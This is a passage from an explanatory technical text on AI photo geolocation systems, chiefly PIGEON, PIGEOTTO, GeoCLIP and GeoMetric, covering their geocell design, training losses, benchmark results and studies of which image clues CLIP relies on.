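PIGEON (Predicting Image Geolocations) uses CLIP's image encoder but returns coordinates, so unlike StreetCLIP, it doesn't need a written list of places. Three Stanford students who played GeoGuessr started it as a class project, according to *Artificial intelligence can find your location in photos, worrying privacy experts* (Brumfiel, 2023), a report for the US broadcaster NPR. Haas and colleagues released the research as a preprint in 2023 and published it at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2024.

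They built two models with the same design. PIGEON takes four Street View images that together show the full circle around a spot, and PIGEOTTO takes one ordinary photo. Both work in three steps:

1. A version of CLIP with extra geographic training turns the image into an embedding.
2. A classifier estimates how likely the photo is to come from each of about 2,000 geocells.
3. The system compares the embedding with those of known locations in the likeliest cells, and returns the coordinates of the best match.

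### Cells that follow borders

Older systems mostly used cells with arbitrary boundaries, so one cell could include parts of two countries with different road signs. Haas and colleagues used administrative boundaries instead. Signs and road markings often change at a border, and many borders follow rivers or mountain ranges, where the landscape changes too. *Interpretable Semantic Photo Geolocation* (2021) had already built cells from administrative areas, keeping the smallest areas that contained enough training photos. But in a large dataset, a single city district can contain far more photos than a typical rural cell. PIGEON's procedure therefore also splits crowded areas:

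1. Start with small administrative areas, such as US counties.
2. Merge neighboring areas until each cell has a minimum number of training photos. Never merge across a national border, and keep to states or provinces where possible.
3. In a crowded cell, find groups of training locations that lie close together, for instance around a landmark. A clustering algorithm called OPTICS does this.
4. Make the largest group a cell of its own, provided that both the group and the remainder have enough photos. To draw the boundary, assign every point on the map to the nearest training location (a Voronoi division). Then repeat with the next group.

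This produced 2,203 cells for PIGEON and 2,076 for PIGEOTTO, less than a tenth as many as PlaNet had. PIGEON's classifier was trained on 100,000 locations, so the average cell contains about 45. The cells can be fairly large because the third step looks for a more precise location inside them.

### Captions about climate and traffic

As with StreetCLIP, Haas and colleagues continued training OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on automatically written captions. Besides the place name, PIGEON's captions can include the climate, the camera's compass direction, the month, and the side of the road on which people drive. The caption for a photo from Johannesburg might include Gauteng, South Africa, and the fact that people there drive on the left.

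If many snowy training photos come from the far north, the model may learn that snow means a polar region. Including the month in the caption, such as December, lets the model associate snow with the season instead. PIGEOTTO's captions describe only the place, the climate and the driving side, because the direction and month came from Street View's metadata.

This stage used about a million Street View images for PIGEON and 4.2 million Flickr photos for PIGEOTTO. To measure its effect, Haas and colleagues compared three versions of the finished PIGEON on 5,000 Street View locations that they had kept out of training:

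| Extra CLIP training | Median error | Within 1 km | Within 25 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 km | 4.5% | 36.2% |
| Captions with the place only | 49.4 km | 4.6% | 38.5% |
| Captions with all the information | 44.4 km | 5.4% | 40.4% |

More than a third of the reduction in median error came from the information other than place names. The resulting embeddings also contain much of that information. Additional prediction layers identified the correct climate zone out of 28 for 75% of the test locations, and the correct month for 45%.

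### Why a near miss should cost less

Next, the researchers froze the image encoder and trained a single linear layer that converts the embedding into a probability for each cell. For PIGEON, they first averaged the embeddings of the four images, which worked better than combining them with extra attention layers.

Ordinary classification treats all wrong cells as equally wrong. For a photo taken in Accra, it would penalize choosing the next cell along the coast as much as choosing a cell in Peru. The classifier would get no information about which cells are neighbors, even though neighboring cells often look alike and a guess in one may be only a few dozen kilometers off.

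Haas and colleagues therefore gave every cell a target that depends on its distance from the photo, a method they call haversine smoothing:

yᵢ = exp( −[d(gᵢ, x) − d(g*, x)] / τ )

Here x is the true location of the photo, gᵢ is the center of cell i, g* is the center of the cell that contains the photo, and d is the great-circle distance in kilometers. The temperature τ, which is 75 for PIGEON and 65 for PIGEOTTO, controls how quickly the target falls with distance.

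Suppose a photo lies 20 km from the center of its own cell, 95 km from the center of a neighboring cell and 770 km from the center of a distant one. With PIGEON's temperature, the targets are:

| Cell | Distance to center | Calculation | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the photo | 20 km | exp(−0/75) | 1 |
| Neighbor | 95 km | exp(−75/75) | 0.37 |
| Distant | 770 km | exp(−750/75) | 0.00005 |

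The penalty in training is −Σ yᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that the classifier assigns to cell i. With smoothing, two classifiers that both give the correct cell 20% can have different penalties. If the first gives the neighbor 70% and the distant cell 10%, its penalty is 1.61 + 0.13 + 0.00 = 1.74. If the second gives the neighbor 10% and the distant cell 70%, its penalty is 1.61 + 0.85 + 0.00 = 2.46. Without smoothing, both would have a penalty of 1.61.

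The penalty in this example is lowest when the classifier assigns probabilities in proportion to the targets, about 73% to the correct cell and 27% to its neighbor. Training therefore teaches the classifier to leave some probability on nearby cells, so its output for a cell is not the chance that the photo lies there.

The formula can give a neighboring cell a higher target than the correct one. If a photo lies near the edge of a large cell, 150 km from that cell's center and 120 km from the neighbor's, the neighbor's target is exp(30/75), or about 1.5, while the correct cell's is 1. This does little harm if the aim is a small distance error, because the neighbor's center is closer to the photo.

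### Comparing the photo with known places

In its last step, PIGEON looks for training locations that resemble the photo, because the center of the chosen cell is often tens of kilometers from where the photo was taken, even when the cell is correct.

The researchers grouped the training locations in each cell into clusters with OPTICS and averaged the image embeddings in each cluster. For a new photo, PIGEON takes the five most likely cells (PIGEOTTO takes 40) and in each one finds the cluster whose average embedding is closest to the photo's. It converts these distances into probabilities and multiplies them by the cells' original probabilities. It then picks the closest single location inside the cluster with the highest product.

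For example, suppose the classifier gives cell A 50% and cell B 40%, while the comparison with clusters favors B by 60% to 40%. The products are 0.20 for A and 0.24 for B, so the system chooses B. PIGEON can move a guess at most 1,000 km in this way, but PIGEOTTO has no such limit.

The system therefore always returns the coordinates of a place in its training data. With 100,000 locations for the whole world, PIGEON often has none close to the photo. Circles with a radius of 1 km around all of them would cover at most about 314,000 square kilometers, or 0.2% of the Earth's land. Street View locations cluster along roads, so a test photo has a better than 0.2% chance of falling inside a circle, but the small number of locations still limits accuracy at street level.

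### What each part adds

On the 5,000 test locations, PIGEON identified the right country 92.0% of the time. Its median error was 44.4 km and its mean error 252 km. Its guesses were within 25 km of the true location 40.4% of the time, within 200 km 78.3% of the time and within 750 km 94.5% of the time, and they averaged 4,525 GeoGuessr points. Brumfiel gave 95% for the right country, which is closer to the share within 750 km. In the most densely populated fifth of the locations, the median error was below 10 km.

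The researchers also removed the parts of the system one after another. Read from top to bottom, this table shows the same experiment in reverse, with each row adding one part to the row above:

| Version | Right country | Median error | Within 1 km | Within 25 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP and a classifier with rectangular cells | 72.1% | 148.0 km | 1.3% | 24.1% |
| + haversine smoothing | 74.7% | 131.1 km | 0.9% | 24.2% |
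| + four images instead of one | 87.6% | 60.8 km | 1.1% | 32.5% |
| + training CLIP's last layer | 87.9% | 61.8 km | 1.1% | 32.7% |
| + predicting climate, month and similar data | 88.0% | 60.6 km | 1.2% | 33.2% |
| + cells based on borders and clusters | 89.4% | 55.5 km | 1.2% | 34.5% |
| + extra CLIP training on captions | 91.1% | 50.0 km | 1.3% | 35.0% |
| + comparison with known locations | 91.8% | 45.5 km | 4.8% | 39.9% |
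| + freezing CLIP's last layer again (PIGEON) | 92.0% | 44.4 km | 5.4% | 40.4% |

Showing the system four images instead of one accounts for 70 of the 104 km by which the median error fell. This changes the input rather than the method, and someone with a single photo can't do it.

Haversine smoothing reduced the mean error from 990 to 877 km but barely changed the share of guesses within 25 km, so it seems to replace some very distant guesses with less distant ones. Comparison with known locations more than tripled the share within 1 km but left the mean error about the same.

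The smallest gains may be noise. Freezing CLIP's last layer put only seven more of the 5,000 locations in the right country. How much a part helps also depends on which other parts are present. Caption training reduced the median error by 5.5 km in this sequence, but by 13.4 km in the finished system, probably because the finished system uses CLIP's embeddings twice, first to choose a cell and then to compare the photo with known locations.

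None of these experiments replaced CLIP with another image encoder, so they measure how much extra caption training of CLIP helps, but not how much CLIP's original caption training contributes to PIGEON's performance. They also don't test whether PIGEON relies on anything like region neurons.

### Matches against human players

Haas and colleagues wrote a browser extension that let PIGEON play GeoGuessr online, and ran 458 matches against people who did not know they were playing a computer. PIGEON had a lower error than players at every skill level, including the Champion Division, the top 0.01% of players. It then played six games against Trevor Rainbolt, a professional player whom the researchers describe as one of the world's best. PIGEON won all six, which would have had a 1 in 64 chance of happening if the two were equally good.

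PIGEON could have memorized some of the places in the online matches, but only 1.8% of those places were within 100 meters of a training location. The researchers argue that top players have probably seen more of the game's locations than PIGEON has.

The format of the game matters more. The online matches were Duels, in which once one player guesses, the other has at least 15 seconds to respond. The human players could use that time to move along the street, while PIGEON had only four images from the starting point. But 15 seconds is often too short to reach a sign with a town's name on it. Official competitions are fast too. GeoGuessr's 2026 league rules allow 60 seconds per round and 15 seconds after the first guess, and two of the three formats forbid moving. The matches therefore measured quick recognition, and they are little evidence of how PIGEON would compare with an investigator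 who can spend an afternoon with maps and a search engine.

The images also all come from Street View, which has clues of its own, such as the tape on Google's car in Ghana. In *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026), expert players explaining their guesses sometimes cited the image quality or where Street View has coverage. PIGEON trained on locations from GeoGuessr and could have learned such cues too. Neither the test nor the matches can show how much it relied on them rather than on knowledge of roads and landscapes.

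Talreja and colleagues also dispute that machines have overtaken the best players. Their three experts, including the 2025 world champion Radu Casapu, named the right country for 90.0%, 96.7% and 97.3% of GeoGuessr scenes, while the best VLM reached 91.2%. They consider the difference small and think it probably depends on the setup. Their experiment did not include PIGEON, whose trained weights are not public, so it doesn't contradict PIGEON's result against Rainbolt, but it suggests that a stronger opponent might have won some games against it.

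Scores from world championship finals suggest the same. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 42 rounds from the 2023 and 2024 finals, in which the better of the two finalists' guesses averaged 4,770 points. PIGEON averaged 4,525 on its own test. The comparison is only rough, because the locations were different and taking the better of two guesses raises the human score above what one player would average.

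PIGEON seems to have been better than almost all GeoGuessr players in 2023, under the game's conditions, but the evidence doesn't show that it was better than all of them. The human lead has probably shrunk since then. Casapu told Georgia Tech (2026) that perhaps only a handful of players could still beat some of the top VLMs.

### PIGEOTTO and ordinary photos

Most people who want to locate a photo don't have a panorama. PIGEOTTO is meant for the single photos they do have, which may show a dinner table or a friend's face. Its classifier was trained on 4,166,186 geotagged Flickr photos and 340,579 landmark photos from Wikipedia, with no Street View images.

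The table compares it with GeoDecoder, a specialized system from 2023 that was the strongest earlier one on most of these measures:

| Test photos | System | Median error | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IM2GPS3k | GeoDecoder | over 200 km | 12.8% | 33.5% | 45.9% | 61.0% | 76.1% |
| IM2GPS3k | PIGEOTTO | 147 km | 11.3% | 36.7% | 53.8% | 72.4% | 85.3% |
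| YFCC4k | GeoDecoder | about 750 km | 10.3% | 24.4% | 33.9% | 50.0% | 68.7% |
| YFCC4k | PIGEOTTO | 383 km | 10.4% | 23.7% | 40.6% | 62.2% | 77.7% |
| GWS15k | GeoDecoder | about 2,500 km | 0.7% | 1.5% | 8.7% | 26.9% | 50.5% |
| GWS15k | PIGEOTTO | 415 km | 0.7% | 9.2% | 31.2% | 65.7% | 85.1% |

PIGEOTTO's advantage was largest at the level of countries and continents, and it had little or none within 1 km. The landmark photos account for only a small part of this advantage. Without them, PIGEOTTO still placed 70.7% of the IM2GPS3k photos within 750 km. On the same photos, it beat StreetCLIP with prompts by 14 points within 25 km and 11 points within 750 km.

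GWS15k is the best of the three sets for testing PIGEOTTO on unfamiliar places. Only 8% of its locations are within 100 meters of a Flickr training photo, compared with 58% to 77% in the four Flickr test sets. PIGEOTTO was also not trained on Street View images, yet it placed about two thirds of the GWS15k images within 750 km of their true locations. The researchers used a reconstruction of GWS15k, but this is unlikely to explain PIGEOTTO's lead of 39 percentage points over GeoDecoder.

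This overlap makes the scores on the Flickr sets harder to interpret. In *GeoSearch*, Le-Duc, Nguyen-Son and Dao (2026) avoided it by testing several systems with reference photos from Mapillary. One of them, GeoRanker from 2025, placed only 5.2% of the YFCC4k photos within 1 km. *X Marks the Spot* reports 32.9% for GeoRanker with Flickr reference photos. Some of that drop may come from Mapillary's street scenes, which look different from Flickr photos. PIGEOTTO also returns the locations of Flickr training photos, so the overlap has probably raised its street-level scores too, though perhaps by less.

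PIGEON's 92% country accuracy is not a reliable guide to how it would do on ordinary photos. Even on Street View, an early version given only one image reached 74.7%. On YFCC4k, half of PIGEOTTO's guesses were more than 383 km off. Many of its failures were on photos with almost no information about the place, such as pictures of a water bottle or a buoy at sea. But it located a photo of someone drinking from a red cup to within 13 km, possibly because it had learned where Flickr users tend to take such pictures.

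Brumfiel tried the system on five unpublished photos from a trip across the United States. It placed a street in San Francisco to within a few blocks and a campsite in Yellowstone to within about 35 miles. It also mistook a Wyoming landscape for one in Colorado, more than 100 miles away, and a canyon in Idaho for a gorge in New Zealand. Five photos are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show how much accuracy can vary between photos.

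PIGEON's and PIGEOTTO's results date from 2023 and 2024, and newer systems have done better. DIG, the system introduced in *X Marks the Spot*, placed 48.6% of the IM2GPS3k photos and 59.7% of the YFCC4k photos within 25 km, compared with PIGEOTTO's 36.7% and 23.7%. DIG was trained on 44 million Flickr photos, about ten times as many as PIGEOTTO, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data rather than a better method.

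## How does GeoCLIP match photos directly to coordinates?

*GeoCLIP* (Vivanco Cepeda, Nayak and Shah, 2023) matches photos with coordinates the way CLIP matches them with captions. It keeps CLIP's image encoder but replaces the text encoder with a location encoder, a network that turns a latitude and longitude into an embedding. Training moves a photo's embedding close to the embedding of the place where it was taken. To locate a new photo, GeoCLIP compares it with a long list of coordinates, called a gallery, and returns the one whose embedding is most similar. The gallery contains no photos, so a user can add a place without a photo of it.

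### From two numbers to an embedding

A degree of longitude spans about 111 km at the equator but only 56 km at 60 degrees north, so raw coordinates exaggerate east-west distances toward the poles. GeoCLIP therefore first places each coordinate on an Equal Earth map, which shows all regions at their correct relative size. But any flat map has edges, so two nearby villages on either side of the 180th meridian in Siberia end up at opposite ends of the map. GeoSearch avoids this by using three coordinates measured from the center of the Earth.

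The next problem is spectral bias, the tendency of an ordinary network with two numbers as input to learn broad patterns quickly and fine ones very slowly. *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains* (Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) explains it with an approximation of training in which each part of the error shrinks in proportion to exp(−ηλt), where t is the training time, η is the learning rate, and λ falls rapidly as the pattern gets finer. If λ were 1 for differences between continents and 0.001 for differences between neighboring towns, the network would need 1,000 times as long to learn the differences between towns.

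Their solution is to give the network waves instead of the raw position:

γ(p) = [cos(2πRp), sin(2πRp)]

Here p is the position on the map and R is a fixed table of random numbers with standard deviation σ. A larger σ produces shorter waves, so the features of two nearby places differ more. On average, the similarity between the features of two places is exp(−2π²σ²d²), where d is the distance between them on the map.

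GeoCLIP uses three values of σ (1, 16 and 256) on a map that is 2 units wide. By a rough calculation, the similarity falls to 37% at about 3,900, 240 and 15 km, respectively. A separate small network processes each set of waves, and the sum of the networks' outputs is an embedding of 512 numbers.

Vivanco Cepeda and colleagues added these parts one at a time and tested each version on IM2GPS3k:

| Version | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
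|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.1% | 11.0% | 41.7% | 67.8% | 83.3% |
| + Equal Earth map | 0.2% | 17.1% | 45.6% | 68.8% | 83.0% |
| + waves at one scale (σ = 16) | 5.4% | 32.0% | 49.4% | 68.4% | 83.0% |
| + extra wrong answers in training | 9.8% | 33.1% | 49.3% | 69.1% | 83.4% |
| + all three scales (GeoCLIP) | 14.1% | 34.5% | 50.7% | 69.7% | 83.8% |

The plain network finds the right continent about as often as the full system, so the other parts matter mostly at short distances. No single scale σ works well at every distance. With σ = 1 alone, GeoCLIP placed only 1.1% of the photos within 1 km. With σ = 256 alone, it placed 13.6% within 1 km, but the share within 750 km fell to 65.1%.

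### Training with coordinates as answers

For each photo, GeoCLIP has to pick the true location from a set of candidates. The penalty has the same form as CLIP's penalty for picking a caption:

−ln [ exp(V·L/τ) / Σ exp(V·Lⱼ/τ) ]

V is the photo's embedding, L is the embedding of its true location, and the sum runs over all candidates. Training also adjusts τ, which controls how sharply the probabilities favor the best match. CLIP picks a caption for each image and an image for each caption, but GeoCLIP only picks a location for each photo.

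The candidates are the 512 coordinates in the batch and another 4,096, mostly from earlier batches. The 4,096 are the extra wrong answers in the table. They add little computation, because the location encoder can embed a coordinate without processing a photo. In a version with one scale, increasing their number to 65,536 reduced the share of photos placed within 1 km from 9.8% to 8.3%.

The image encoder is OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 with two new layers on top. Vivanco Cepeda and colleagues trained the new layers and the location encoder on 4.72 million Flickr photos but left CLIP unchanged. They could therefore compute CLIP's output once per photo and reuse it, which shortened a pass through the data from about 27 hours to 15 minutes. Retraining CLIP as well gave worse results, possibly because CLIP lost some of what it had learned.

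Because of this choice, findings about the inside of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 also hold for GeoCLIP's image encoder, whereas PIGEON's differs from the original.

### How accurate is it?

The table compares GeoCLIP with PIGEOTTO. GeoCLIP's YFCC4k scores are those listed in *X Marks the Spot*.

| Test photos | System | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IM2GPS3k | GeoCLIP | 14.1% | 34.5% | 50.7% | 69.7% | 83.8% |
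| IM2GPS3k | PIGEOTTO | 11.3% | 36.7% | 53.8% | 72.4% | 85.3% |
| YFCC4k | GeoCLIP | 9.6% | 19.3% | 32.6% | 55.0% | 74.7% |
| YFCC4k | PIGEOTTO | 10.4% | 23.7% | 40.6% | 62.2% | 77.7% |
| GWS15k | GeoCLIP | 0.6% | 3.1% | 16.9% | 45.7% | 74.1% |
| GWS15k | PIGEOTTO | 0.7% | 9.2% | 31.2% | 65.7% | 85.1% |

GeoCLIP outperforms PIGEOTTO only within 1 km on IM2GPS3k. The two systems trained on similar numbers of Flickr photos, so the amount of data can't explain much of the difference. PIGEOTTO's extra CLIP training on place names may explain more of it. The GWS15k scores are harder to compare because PIGEOTTO was tested on a reconstruction of that test set.

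GeoCLIP beat GeoDecoder at every distance on IM2GPS3k, but most of that lead seems to come from CLIP. When Vivanco Cepeda and colleagues put an ordinary geocell classifier on the same CLIP encoder, it placed 67.4% of the photos within 750 km, compared with 61.0% for GeoDecoder. Matching coordinates instead of choosing a cell added another 2.3 points at that distance, 2.7 points within 1 km and only 0.2 within 25 km.

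CLIP probably also explains much of GeoCLIP's success with little training data. Trained on 5% of the photos (about 236,000), GeoCLIP still placed 31.1% of IM2GPS3k within 25 km and 67.6% within 750 km. With the same cut, the accuracy of an older classifier, ISNs, fell from 28.0% to 9.6% within 25 km and from 49.7% to 25.1% within 750 km. But ISNs dates from 2018, so it couldn't build on CLIP. A fairer test would reduce the training data for the classifier that uses CLIP, but the GeoCLIP paper does not report one.

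### Unseen places and the limits of a gallery

A geocell classifier cannot choose an area that has no cell, and adding a cell means retraining the classifier. GeoCLIP can embed any coordinate on Earth, even one far from every training photo, but the embedding may be poor because it depends on what the network learned from other places. Klemmer, Rolf and colleagues (2023) point out in *SatCLIP* that GeoCLIP's training photos strongly overrepresent Western countries.

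In practice, GeoCLIP, like PIGEON, returns a place where someone took a training photo, because Vivanco Cepeda and colleagues filled its standard galleries with coordinates sampled from those photos.

GeoCLIP's accuracy within 1 km fell from 14.1% to 0.02% when the gallery was a million points spread evenly over land. Each of those points represents about 148 square kilometers, so only about 2% of land lies within 1 km of a point. Covering all land at that distance would take roughly 57 million points.

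Spacing can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy within 25 km also fell, from 34.5% to 12.9%, even though every spot on land had a gallery point well within that distance. A gallery made from training photos has many entries in Paris and few in the Sahara, which presumably helps because the test photos are distributed similarly. The even gallery also includes many places that GeoCLIP has learned little about, and some of these may match a photo by chance.

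A denser gallery helps only up to a point. Enlarging it from 21,000 to 100,000 training coordinates raised accuracy within 1 km from 11.9% to 14.1%, but a million coordinates gave 14.0%. In another test, the gallery consisted of the test photos' own coordinates, about 3,000 in all, so it always included the right answer. GeoCLIP still missed by more than 1 km on 70% of the photos. Its main difficulty at street level is therefore recognizing the right place, even when the gallery includes it.

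Users who know roughly where a photo was taken can shorten the list of coordinates that GeoCLIP compares with it. When the researchers kept only coordinates within 25 km of the true location, as if the city were known, GeoCLIP placed 26.2% of the photos within 1 km.

DIG, the system in *X Marks the Spot*, uses GeoCLIP's location encoder without a gallery. It starts from random numbers, turns them step by step into a location embedding that fits the photo, and decodes that embedding into coordinates. Doing without a gallery matters most on OpenStreetView-5M, where a gallery of training coordinates can never contain the exact spot. On IM2GPS3k, a version of DIG trained on 4.1 million photos placed 17.3% of test photos within 1 km of their true location and 41.6% within 25 km. Some of its lead over GeoCLIP may come from its image features, which combine StreetCLIP with DINOv3, the successor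 to DINOv2.

### Searching the map with words

GeoCLIP was not trained on text, but it can process text queries because CLIP places images and captions in a shared space. The user passes a phrase through CLIP's text encoder and GeoCLIP's two new layers, then compares the result with the embeddings of points around the world. Coloring each point by its similarity to the phrase produces a map. For "Desert", the map highlights the world's desert regions. The GeoCLIP paper also shows maps for "Boston, Massachusetts", "Colosseum, Rome" and "Niagara Falls".

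These are selected examples, with no measure of how often such maps are right. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (Betti, Ricke and colleagues, 2026) went in the opposite direction, describing GeoCLIP's location embeddings as combinations of a few words from a list of 2,000. The words for Paris were fairly specific. Those for Siberia included "tundra", but also general terms unrelated to geography. The combinations had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.4 with the original embeddings, so the words capture part of what GeoCLIP represents about a place.

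### GeoMetric and the problem of look-alikes

In *GeoMetric*, Cui, Shi and colleagues (2026) give the example of three nearly identical towers in Paris, Hangzhou and Shenzhen. A system that compares appearance will place photos of them close together. They also argue that GeoCLIP's design doesn't force its embeddings to reflect distance, so two points a few kilometers apart could have less similar embeddings than two points on different continents.

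Their location encoder keeps the Equal Earth map and GeoCLIP's three scales, but the weight of each scale can vary from place to place. It also has 64 anchor points, spread evenly over the globe, each with its own learned embedding. Every coordinate receives a mixture of these embeddings, with weights proportional to exp(−d/τ), where d is the great-circle distance to the anchor and τ starts at 2,000 km, so nearby places receive similar mixtures. With only two anchors, 1,000 and 3,000 km away, the weights would initially be 73% and 27%.

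Cui and colleagues also added captions with place names to the training and stopped counting locations less than 25 km apart as wrong answers for each other. GeoMetric also predicts differently, by comparing the new photo with 4.1 million reference photos, so the location encoder affects the result only through training. A VLM can then choose among the ten best matches.

Without the VLM, GeoMetric placed 36.8% of the IM2GPS3k photos within 25 km, compared with 32.2% for the researchers' reconstruction of GeoCLIP. On YFCC4k, it placed 27.0% of photos within 1 km, compared with 10.0% for GeoCLIP. Most of that larger gain probably comes from the reference photos, since DualGeo, another system that searches photos, reached 26.9%.

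Removing only the anchors lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.6 points across the two tests and raised the median error on IM2GPS3k from 186 to 200 km. Removing the captions raised that error more, to 235 km. Building distance into the encoder therefore had a small measured benefit. Cui and colleagues did not test replicas such as the towers separately, and distances between coordinates can't help if a photo shows nothing that distinguishes the copy from the original.

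With the VLM, GeoMetric had the best score in 15 of 20 comparisons across four test sets. But the tables leave out GeoRanker, which has higher scores at all five distances on both IM2GPS3k and YFCC4k, according to *X Marks the Spot*.

### Units inside location encoders

Location encoders have uses beyond photos, such as predicting temperature or where a species lives. SatCLIP learned to match coordinates with 100,000 satellite images spread over the world's land. *Climplicit* (Dollinger, Robert and colleagues, 2025) introduced an encoder for ecology that learned to predict temperature, rainfall, wind and other climate data from a coordinate and a month.

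Betti and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the embeddings of these two encoders and GeoCLIP, with about 20 active features per location. They measured how well the features reconstructed the embeddings:

| Location encoder | Learned from | R², points spread over land | R², places with Flickr photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoCLIP | Flickr photos | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| SatCLIP | satellite images | 0.96 | 0.99 |
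| Climplicit | climate data | 0.92 | 0.99 |

GeoCLIP's scores may be low because of its short waves. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (Rao, Rußwurm and colleagues, 2025) estimates the number of independent directions in which an embedding varies among neighboring points. Three distance-based methods gave 11 to 13 for GeoCLIP and about 2 for SatCLIP, though an angle-based method found a much smaller difference. If GeoCLIP's embedding changes a lot from one town to the next, 20 features may be too few to describe it.

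That detail helps locate photos. DIG placed 17.3% of the IM2GPS3k photos within 1 km of their true locations with GeoCLIP's location encoder, but only 2.4% with SatCLIP's.

The clearest units came from Climplicit. Betti and colleagues looked at images from the places where each unit was most active, and found units for rainforest in the Amazon basin, deserts in Australia and archaeological sites in the Middle East. Another unit was active at places in the Middle East where people had photographed a wedding canopy and a dance.

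The last two labels are easy to misread, because Climplicit learned from climate data and has no information about ruins or weddings. The unit for archaeological sites presumably responds to an area with a certain climate, so it would probably be just as active at a parking lot next to the ruins. The ruins likely appear because visitors to that area photograph them.

A region neuron in CLIP responds to what is in a picture, so a Brazil neuron could activate for a Brazilian flag photographed in London. A unit in a location encoder receives only a coordinate (and, in Climplicit, a month), so its activation for that location is the same whether or not the flag is there. Such units can show how an encoder divides up the Earth, but they provide no evidence that CLIP's region neurons help to locate photos.

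## Which clues in a photo do these systems use?

Vegetation, buildings, road markings and signs seem to help, but some of the evidence is much stronger than the rest. An attribution map highlights the parts of a photo that contributed most to a model's score, and a VLM can list its clues in words. Neither method shows whether the answer would change without the clue. Researchers have to alter the photo and rerun the model to find that out.

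### What PIGEON's attribution maps highlight

Haas and colleagues published attribution maps for two Street View images, one from Canada and one from New Zealand. Each map marks the areas that contributed to the image's match with the correct caption, such as "This photo is located in Canada". The maps highlight vegetation, road markings, utility poles and signs. Professional GeoGuessr players use the same clues, although nobody had taught the model their strategies.

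Two images can only illustrate what the model might be doing. The maps also explain the match between an image and a caption, but PIGEON locates a photo by choosing a geocell and comparing the photo with known places. So a highlighted utility pole may have had no effect on PIGEON's answer.

PIGEON's failures roughly indicate which clues it relies on. It was least certain about tunnels, forests, stadiums, open water, and dark or indoor scenes, where most of the highlighted clues are missing. Its sister model PIGEOTTO could sometimes locate a photo from plants alone, and placed a close-up of leaves within 671 km of the true location. But it confused the wine regions of Victoria in Australia and Marlborough in New Zealand.

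### Removing clues from street photos of Los Angeles

In *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?* (2026), Lee, Park and colleagues altered photos to see which changes affected CLIP's answers. They collected 9,085 Street View images from eight parts of Greater Los Angeles: Downtown, Pasadena, Beverly Hills, Santa Monica, Hollywood, Long Beach, Venice Beach and Koreatown. These areas have similar roads, plants and buildings, so telling them apart requires finer clues than telling countries apart.

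The researchers trained several versions of OpenCLIP's ViT-L-14 on 6,359 of the images and tested them on 1,363. The first three methods in the table leave the image encoder frozen, and the last three adapt it:

| Method | What training changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Nothing | 39.0% |
| Adjusted text scores | Scale and offset of the match with each prompt | 41.5% |
| Linear classifier | A classifier on CLIP's embeddings | 38.5% |
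| Last block | The encoder's last block and a classifier | 75.9% |
| LoRA | Small matrices added to the encoder's layers | 78.4% |
| Full retraining | The whole encoder and a classifier | 82.1% |

Adapting the encoder roughly doubled the accuracy. The gain from full retraining ranged from 7 points in Venice Beach to 61 in Hollywood. CLIP's original embeddings may still contain the necessary information, despite the low scores with a frozen encoder. On Country211, a linear classifier scored about 10 points higher than prompts, and Lee and colleagues call for stronger probes than they used.

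Next, they used automatic detectors to find text, vehicles, vegetation and sky in the test images, and filled those areas in from the surrounding pixels. These are the results for the LoRA model:

| Removed | Answers changed | Number of images |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetation | 7.9% | 108 |
| Sky | 5.7% | 77 |
| Vehicles | 1.9% | 26 |
| Text | 1.8% | 25 |

Vegetation and sky may matter more partly because they cover more of the image. The researchers also removed random areas of the same size for comparison, but they warn against ranking the clues by importance because the detectors vary in quality. The figures include every changed answer, even changes from one wrong answer to another.

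The sky could be informative because tall buildings hide more of it. Its color might also reveal the day Google's car drove through. The small effect of text makes sense because the model shrinks each image to 224 by 224 pixels, and most signs are probably unreadable at that size. A model that takes larger images might rely on text much more.

Even without vegetation, the LoRA model gave the same answer for 92% of the images. Most of its answers therefore don't depend on any one of these four clues, perhaps because the others are enough.

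### Shuffling the scene

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the arrangement of a scene matters. They cut each image into square blocks and shuffled them, which preserves what is inside each block but not how the blocks fit together. The table shows how many answers changed:

| Method | 16-pixel blocks | 32-pixel blocks | 64-pixel blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.3% |
| Adjusted text scores | 14.6% | 9.2% | 6.5% |
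| Linear classifier | 10.8% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Last block | 45.6% | 41.3% | 36.1% |
| LoRA | 43.2% | 30.5% | 22.7% |
| Full retraining | 42.9% | 28.7% | 17.2% |

The adapted models changed their answers much more often, so they seem to depend more on an intact scene. But shuffling also cuts objects apart and creates artificial edges, and its effects are not specific to geolocation. In a control test on 2,000 shuffled photos from Caltech101, a standard set of object photos, the accuracy of unadapted CLIP fell from 89.7% to 33.9% with the smallest blocks, 61.4% with the middle size and 78.6% with the largest.

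The control also makes the frozen encoder's low figures look odd. Shuffling photos into the smallest blocks removed most of CLIP's accuracy on objects but changed only 12% of its answers about Los Angeles. CLIP may have been relying on colors and textures, which survive shuffling. Or it may have tended to choose the same few areas whatever the photo showed, in which case shuffling would rarely change the answer.

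The adapted models rely on more than arrangement. When the researchers reduced the images to outlines, the fully retrained model was right 38.3% of the time, compared with 21.5% for unadapted CLIP. But the retrained model kept only 47% of its original accuracy, while unadapted CLIP kept 55%.

The biggest weakness of the study is the overlap between training and test images. Google supplied up to four views in different directions from each spot, and the researchers divided the images at random. As a result, 55% of the test images share their coordinates with a training image, and 80% are within 50 meters of one. An adapted model could recognize a particular street corner without learning what Hollywood generally looks like. That would raise its accuracy and might also explain why shuffling affects the model so much. The study also covers only one metropolitan area and one random seed, so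 small differences, such as the one between text and vehicles, could be due to chance.

### Marks of the camera and the car

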